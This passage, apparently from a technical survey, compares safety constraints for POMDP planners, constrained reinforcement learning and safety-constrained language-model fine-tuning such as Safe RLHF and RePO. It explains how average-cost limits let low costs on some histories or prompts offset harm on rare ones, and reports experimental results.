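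The probabilistic constraint also allows unsafe actions on rare histories, because it limits the total probability of bad histories but not how bad they may be. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the 1% warning uses up the whole tolerance, and the robot may drive on even if damage is certain and has a cost of one million. An average budget of 1 would cap the conditional cost of that history at 100, so in this respect the probabilistic constraint is weaker than the average cost constraint of a C-POMDP.

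A multiplier makes the incentive clear. Let $\lambda$ now be the price per unit of probability that a sequence fails the condition, and leave out discounting. On a history where every belief has been safe so far, letting the condition fail is worthwhile when

$$\Delta R > \lambda.$$

In a C-POMDP the right-hand side was $\lambda\,\Delta C$, but here it does not depend on the amount of harm. Once a single belief falls below $\delta$, the sequence has already failed, so the constraint gives the robot no reason to limit further damage.

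Any $\epsilon$ above zero also allows offsetting. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that the probability in their constraint equals the expected value of an indicator, which is 1 if the sequence meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The constraint is therefore an average limit in which each failed sequence costs 1 and the budget is $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an observation with probability 0.01 can lead to failure every time if no other observation ever does.

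Only $\epsilon = 0$, the zero-budget version described earlier, removes offsetting. A constraint at the start then automatically applies at each later belief too.

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that chance constraints, which limit the probability that the robot's actual path leaves the safe region, pool paths from different observation sequences. Some planners impose the limit only at the root of the search tree, the belief from which planning starts. In that case, if the robot follows a fixed list of actions, the observations do not affect the calculation. Other planners impose the limit at every belief where the robot still has to act. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this better, but each limit still pools all the paths below that belief, and they know of no accepted way to set the threshold at each depth.

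The belief condition can also take severity into account. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest replacing the probability of safety with a limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the robot's distance outside the safe region, which is the average distance over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If two beliefs both give a 5% chance of hitting an obstacle, by a centimetre in one and a metre in the other, their 5% CVaRs are a centimetre and a metre. With $\epsilon = 0$, this limits severity within every belief, but a larger $\epsilon$ still exempts the worst histories.

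The anytime planner that Zhitnikov and Indelman published in 2024 uses $\epsilon = 0$. The planner checks the condition each time the search adds a belief to its tree. If the belief fails, the planner deletes the action that led there and subtracts that action's contribution from the values and visit counts higher in the tree. The search can stop at any time, and the action it returns is safe at every belief found so far.

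The guarantee does not cover observations the search has not sampled. If the planner samples 200 outcomes of an action, it misses a warning that has a 1% chance of appearing 13% of the time, and one that has a 0.1% chance 82% of the time. The extra check just before each observation, described earlier, partly compensates, because the belief at that point equals the average of the beliefs that may follow. That helps when the search is short, but a rare danger barely changes the average. If the robot is certainly safe after 99% of observations and certainly unsafe after the rest, the average probability of safety is 0.99, which passes a threshold of 0.9.

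More search closes this gap but makes the constraint stricter, because each new sample is another chance to find an unsafe belief. If the model allowed movements of any size, every action would eventually fail the constraint. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore assume the robot can move only a limited distance in each step.

### Weighting the worst observations at each step

CVaR can also shape the planner's objective. In 2026 Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, adapted three standard planners to minimise

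$$V(b) = \min_a \Big[\,C(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(b^{a,o})\big)\Big],$$

where the CVaR is over the next observation $o$, and $C$ is a single cost that can include reward as a negative amount. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary planning. With a smaller $\alpha$, the planner considers only the worst share of the next beliefs, and it does so again at every step.

In the warning example, with rewards left out and $\alpha = 0.01$, a plan to drive on regardless scores 50.5 instead of 1, because the warning makes up all of the worst 1%. If the warning's probability is below $\alpha$, its rarity lowers the score again. A warning with probability 0.001 fills only a tenth of the worst 1%, so the plan scores 0.1 × 50.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

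Nesting the CVaR in this way keeps plans consistent over time, which a single CVaR of the total cost does not do. Suppose a warning has probability 0.01, and runs without it cost nothing. After the warning, the agent can either accept a cost of 50 or take a gamble that has a 4% chance of costing 1,000 and otherwise costs nothing, with the outcome revealed by the next observation. At the start, the worst 1% of runs are those with the warning, and their average cost is 50 if the agent accepts the fixed cost and 40 if it gambles, so it plans to gamble. Once the warning arrives, the worst 1% of the remaining outcomes all cost 1,000, so an agent that re-plans accepts the cost of 50 instead.

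In the nested version, the gamble has a value of 1,000 at the warning both when the agent plans ahead and when it gets there, so the agent always plans to pay. More generally, each value depends only on the values one step later, and lowering any of those later values can never raise the CVaR. The planner can therefore find the best continuation after each observation separately, as Bellman's principle requires. With a single CVaR of the total cost, the planner would have to track the whole distribution of costs, which Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, describe as intractable.

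Iterated CVaR is an objective rather than a budget, so enough reward can justify any cost. Suppose the cave rover scores each action by cost minus reward, where lower is better, and uses $\alpha = 0.5$. Entering tunnel A scores 8 − 12 = −4 after a "rocky" reading and 2 − 12 = −10 after a "clear" one. The worst half of the readings is the "rocky" one, so tunnel A's overall score is −4. The detour scores 5 − 10 = −5, so the rover takes it, as it would under a recursive constraint. With an ordinary average, tunnel A would score −7 and the rover would enter it.

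But a rover already at the tunnel with a "rocky" reading would drive in, because −4 is better than the 0 it gets for turning away. The nested objective makes the rover avoid the situation without making it act more safely once there. To stop it at the tunnel, the designer would have to weight each unit of cost at more than 1.5 units of reward, and the C-POMDP was meant to spare designers from guessing such weights.

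The rover's decision at the tunnel does not depend on $\alpha$ because the immediate cost is still an average over hidden states. Pariente and Indelman criticise their earlier method for this and propose applying CVaR to the immediate cost instead. The planner then evaluates each action by the worst states its belief allows, but it takes an ordinary average over future observations, so low costs on some histories can again offset high costs on others.

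Repeated pessimism also makes the values hard to estimate. The error bound for iterated CVaR includes the factor

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{n-k}{\alpha^k},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps left. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 123 for three steps and about 1.2 billion for ten. Pariente and Indelman used $\alpha = 0.1$ and a horizon of ten in their experiments, where the bound is too loose to be of any use.

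Over 200 runs per planner on each of two benchmark problems, the adapted planners still lowered their own criterion, the iterated CVaR, by between 17% and 51% compared with the originals. However, the evaluation sampled only five next beliefs at each of three steps, and at this $\alpha$ the estimate is the worst of the five. A belief with probability 0.01 appears among five samples about 5% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about rare histories.

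### The verdicts compared

The table applies each rule to the robot with the warning, using a limit of 1 for costs, 0.1 for risk, and 0.01 for $\alpha$. The last column covers a robot that cannot stop. For the sample-path limit, driving on after the warning means a cost of 50.5 per step for the rest of the run.

| Rule | May the robot drive on after a 1% warning? | After a 0.1% warning? | If it cannot stop |
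|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget | Yes | Yes, even at a cost of 500 | Plan is feasible |
| Recursive budget | No | No | No feasible plan |
| Sample-path limit | No | No | No feasible plan |
| Risk threshold in every state | No | No | Drives on as the least unsafe action |
| Belief condition on 99% of sequences | Yes, at any cost | Yes, with 0.9% left for other histories | Plan is feasible |
| Belief condition on all sequences | No, if the search finds the warning | No, but the search is likelier to miss it | No feasible plan |
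| Iterated CVaR | If the reward is high enough | If the reward is high enough | Drives on |

Only the constraint that applies the threshold in every state forbids the robot from driving on when it can stop and still gives it a plan when it cannot stop. It does this by averaging over unavoidable danger, so it would also let the robot choose a road that might leave it unable to stop.

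## Learned policies and language models under an average constraint

The planners in the earlier sections start with a model of the world. A reinforcement learning agent must learn each action's cost from its own runs, usually under the same average budget with one multiplier, $\lambda$. After each batch of runs, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then adjusts $\lambda$ based on the average cost, as a planner does.

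### Offsetting and sampling error

The algorithm of Zaccaria and colleagues shows how offsetting arises during learning. In each round, it multiplies the probability of every action at a history by $e^{\eta Q}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $Q$ is the estimated future reward minus $\lambda$ times the future cost, and $\eta$ is a step size. If a dangerous action has extra reward $\Delta R$ and extra cost $\Delta C$ compared with a cautious one, each round multiplies the odds of the dangerous action by

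$$e^{\eta(\Delta R - \lambda\,\Delta C)}.$$

This is the planner's multiplier test applied gradually, and it again does not depend on the probability of the history. If $\Delta R = 30$, $\Delta C = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the exponent is positive, so the agent moves towards the dangerous action in every round, even when all its estimates are exact.

Now suppose $\lambda = 5$. With exact estimates, the exponent is negative and the agent learns to be cautious. But if the history has probability 0.001, it appears about ten times in 10,000 runs, and an agent that tries the dangerous action half the time sees about five outcomes of that action. If the extra cost of 10 comes from a 10% chance of damage worth 100, there is a 59% chance that none of the five includes damage. In that case, the agent estimates the extra cost at zero and learns to take the dangerous action.

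More data would correct the mistake at $\lambda = 5$, but it would not change the choice at $\lambda = 1$. A team that finds a learned policy acting dangerously on a rare history therefore needs to know whether the cause is a bad estimate, which extra simulations of that history would fix, or offsetting, which requires a different constraint.

Ordinary policy-gradient methods also learn slowly on rare histories. They weight every run in a batch equally, so the size of the update at a history is proportional to that history's probability. Rarity doesn't change the direction of the update, but the agent may stay close to its initial behaviour on rare histories for a long time.

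### A guarantee that averages over training

Zaccaria and colleagues make the learning problem finite by keeping only the last $l+1$ observations and the last $l$ actions. Their algorithm treats each such window as a visible state. Their test problem has five observations and four actions, so $l = 4$ already gives 800,000 full windows.

Forgetting older observations is safe only if they soon stop mattering. The analysis therefore assumes that when two different beliefs receive the same action and observation, the difference between them shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\kappa$. For costs of at most 1 per step, the error in a policy's expected cost is then at most

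$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, this is 12.5 at $l = 4$, which is uninformative because the total cost can never exceed 10. The assumption also fails for fixed hazards such as the rocks in the cave. After one "clear" reading the probability of rocks is 0.2, and after two it is about 0.06. A "rocky" reading then raises these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.2, so the difference between them grows from 0.14 to 0.3.

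The guarantee on cost bounds

$$\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[V_C^{\pi_k}(b_0)-\hat{c}\,\big]\right]_+,$$

where $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_{K-1}$ are the policies from $K$ rounds of training and $[x]_+$ is $x$ or zero, whichever is larger. On top of the C-POMDP's usual averages, the expectation averages over errors in estimation, and the sum averages over rounds of training. Because the algorithm's overall violation is set to zero only after the sum, cheap policies can offset expensive ones. If half the policies cost twice the budget and the other half cost nothing, the violation is zero. Zaccaria and colleagues state that the guarantee covers neither each round nor the final policy.

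The paper's only limit on the cost of a single history is the assumption that no step costs more than 1. The proof does show that at every history, however rare, the future cost in the window model differs from the true future cost by at most $\delta(l)$. This bounds only the model's error, so a history can still be very costly if its modelled future cost is also high. A designer could use this bound to limit the true future cost to at most $\hat{c}$ at every history, by keeping the modelled future cost at or below $\hat{c} - \delta(l)$ in every window.

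The guarantee also assumes accurate estimates for every window-action pair. When the agent learns from samples, it must keep visiting every pair to get them, and Zaccaria and colleagues note that their policy update does not ensure this. Their sample-based test begins with 2,000 runs of 100 steps, or 200,000 steps in total. At $l = 4$ there are about 3.2 million window-action pairs, so most have no data after these initial runs. Each later round adds 64 runs.

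The test problem is a 7 × 7 grid with unsafe cells and an average cost budget of 0.692. After 10,000 rounds, policies with $l = 4$ earned a reward of 3.33, close to the 3.43 of a near-optimal reference, but their average cost was still 34% over the budget. Policies that used only the current observation had a cost of about twice the budget.

### A multiplier for every state

Some learning methods replace the single multiplier with a neural network that computes a separate one for each state, similar to the local multipliers used in tree search. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) limits the expected cost separately for each state in which a run can start. In its emergency braking example, a car that starts too close and too fast will crash whatever it does. The multiplier for such a state keeps growing during training, so a very large value is a sign that no policy is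 safe from there. The limit still averages over everything that happens after the start, so low costs on other histories can offset an unsafe action after a later warning.

Ma and colleagues also present a theorem that the best reward under their separate limits is at least as high as under an average limit. When every starting state has a safe policy, this can be true only if the two rewards are equal. Their own proof shows that any policy within the separate limits also meets the average limit, so the best reward under the average limit is at least as high. Higher rewards in experiments must therefore come from better training.

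These networks can also fail on rare states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that once a policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data no longer includes it. The network may then stop assigning the penalty even though the hazard remains. It may also extend a penalty to nearby safe states. Their method adds a penalty on the squared violation, which responds immediately, and trains the network towards a calculated target for each multiplier. The method assumes that the agent observes the state and that actions have deterministic outcomes, so it does not apply directly to a POMDP.

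### Average safety limits in language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to score highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) add a separate cost model that scores harm. They first write the safety constraint as a limit on every response to every prompt. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee such a limit, they instead limit the average cost over prompts and responses, using one multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason for relaxing the limit.

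The prompt plays the part of the observed history. The model has read it before responding, yet low costs on other prompts can make up for a harmful response to this one. Training usually also includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a fixed multiplier, the best possible model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

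The formula does not include how often people send the prompt, just as the planner's test does not include the probability of a history.

Offsetting is easier with these cost scores than in a C-POMDP with non-negative costs, because safe responses score below zero and unsafe ones score above it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response scores −10 and another scores 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

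The scale of the scores makes this worse. Dai and colleagues train the cost model so that $1/(1+e^{-C})$ estimates the probability that a response with score $C$ is harmful. Lowering one response's score from −5 to −10 reduces its estimated probability of harm by less than one percentage point. But in the average, that reduction offsets an increase from 0 to 5 in another response's score, which raises that response's estimated probability of harm from 50% to 99%.

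An average limit can still improve safety a great deal. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B under such a limit in three rounds, and the share of its responses that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model and added the attack prompts that worked to the training set. This makes dangerous prompts more common in training, which tightens the limit on each one and provides more samples. But after release, users choose the prompts, and someone who wants a harmful response can keep sending a prompt that produces it.

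### Removing the credit for safe responses

Peng and colleagues replace the cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ and require the average of this new cost to be zero, so a very safe response can no longer offset a harmful one. This is the zero budget from earlier, applied to a cost that cannot be negative. Their method, RePO, still uses one multiplier for all prompts. The multiplier rises whenever a batch contains unsafe responses, never falls, and stops at a fixed maximum. Because of that maximum, a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty on some prompts.

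The most direct evidence comes from a model whose average cost was already below zero while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Peng and colleagues also compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method with an average limit. They trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They measured helpfulness as the change in the reward model's score relative to the starting model.

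| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
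| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's mean cost was well below the limit of zero on both models, yet 9% and 23% of responses were still unsafe. RePO produced fewer unsafe responses, with no loss of helpfulness by this measure. But its mean cost was also lower, so part of the gain may come from stronger pressure towards safety in general. Comparing the methods at equal mean cost would isolate the effect of offsetting. SACPO's result on Llama3.2-3B provides little evidence about offsetting, because its mean cost was above zero.

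The cost model that scored these responses also guided the training, so the scores probably overstate their safety. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe, though mostly on other prompts.

### A limit for each training example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give every training example its own multiplier. For safety, they set a minimum probability of refusing each unsafe prompt and a maximum probability of refusing each safe one. Within those limits, the model should stay as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 12,000 safety examples from the BeaverTails dataset and 1,000 ordinary instructions.

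With separate limits, the model refused all unsafe test prompts from BeaverTails, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit lowered the win rate by 9%. On the worst 5% of test examples, the mean constraint loss was 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with an average limit. When Hounie and colleagues tightened the average limit in a search-ranking task, the largest violations remained. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a smaller budget does not remove the extra allowance for rare histories.

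Their method also penalises the square of each example's violation, so separate multipliers may not explain the whole improvement. The multipliers belong to the training examples, so a kind of prompt missing from the training set has none, and there is no proof that the limit holds for new prompts.

Some limits conflict with the main task or come from unusual examples. Hounie and colleagues let training relax these limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. At one setting, the model stayed closer to the helpful reference, but the share of harmless responses on a second set of prompts fell from 96% to 77%.

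Other researchers keep a single constraint but change what it measures. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Where the comparison with planning breaks down

A planner receives its costs as part of the problem, but a language model trains on a learned estimate of harm. The cost models of Dai and colleagues classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly, and human raters agreed with each other on safety only 67% of the time. If the cost model mistakes a harmful response for a safe one, neither an average limit nor a limit on each prompt will stop it.

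Language model training also rarely reaches an exact optimum. A planner in a POMDP can change the action at one history without changing the others, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on common prompts also changes its responses to rare ones. A harmful response may therefore be a failure to learn rather than a trade-off that improves the objective. In two of the three tasks tested by Hounie and colleagues, separate limits gave a better score on the main objective than an average limit did. This could not happen with exact solutions to the training problem at the same threshold, because any model that meets every separate limit also meets the average limit.

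Safe RLHF covers a single prompt and response, and the cost model scores only the complete response. There is no past cost to carry forward, so a recursive budget would reduce to a limit on each prompt. This limit is easier to meet than the one in the faulty machine example, because the model can nearly always refuse. Dai and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations with several turns. In such a conversation, a user might reveal a harmful purpose only after the model has given part of the help, and the limit would have to account for both what the model has said and what it may say next.
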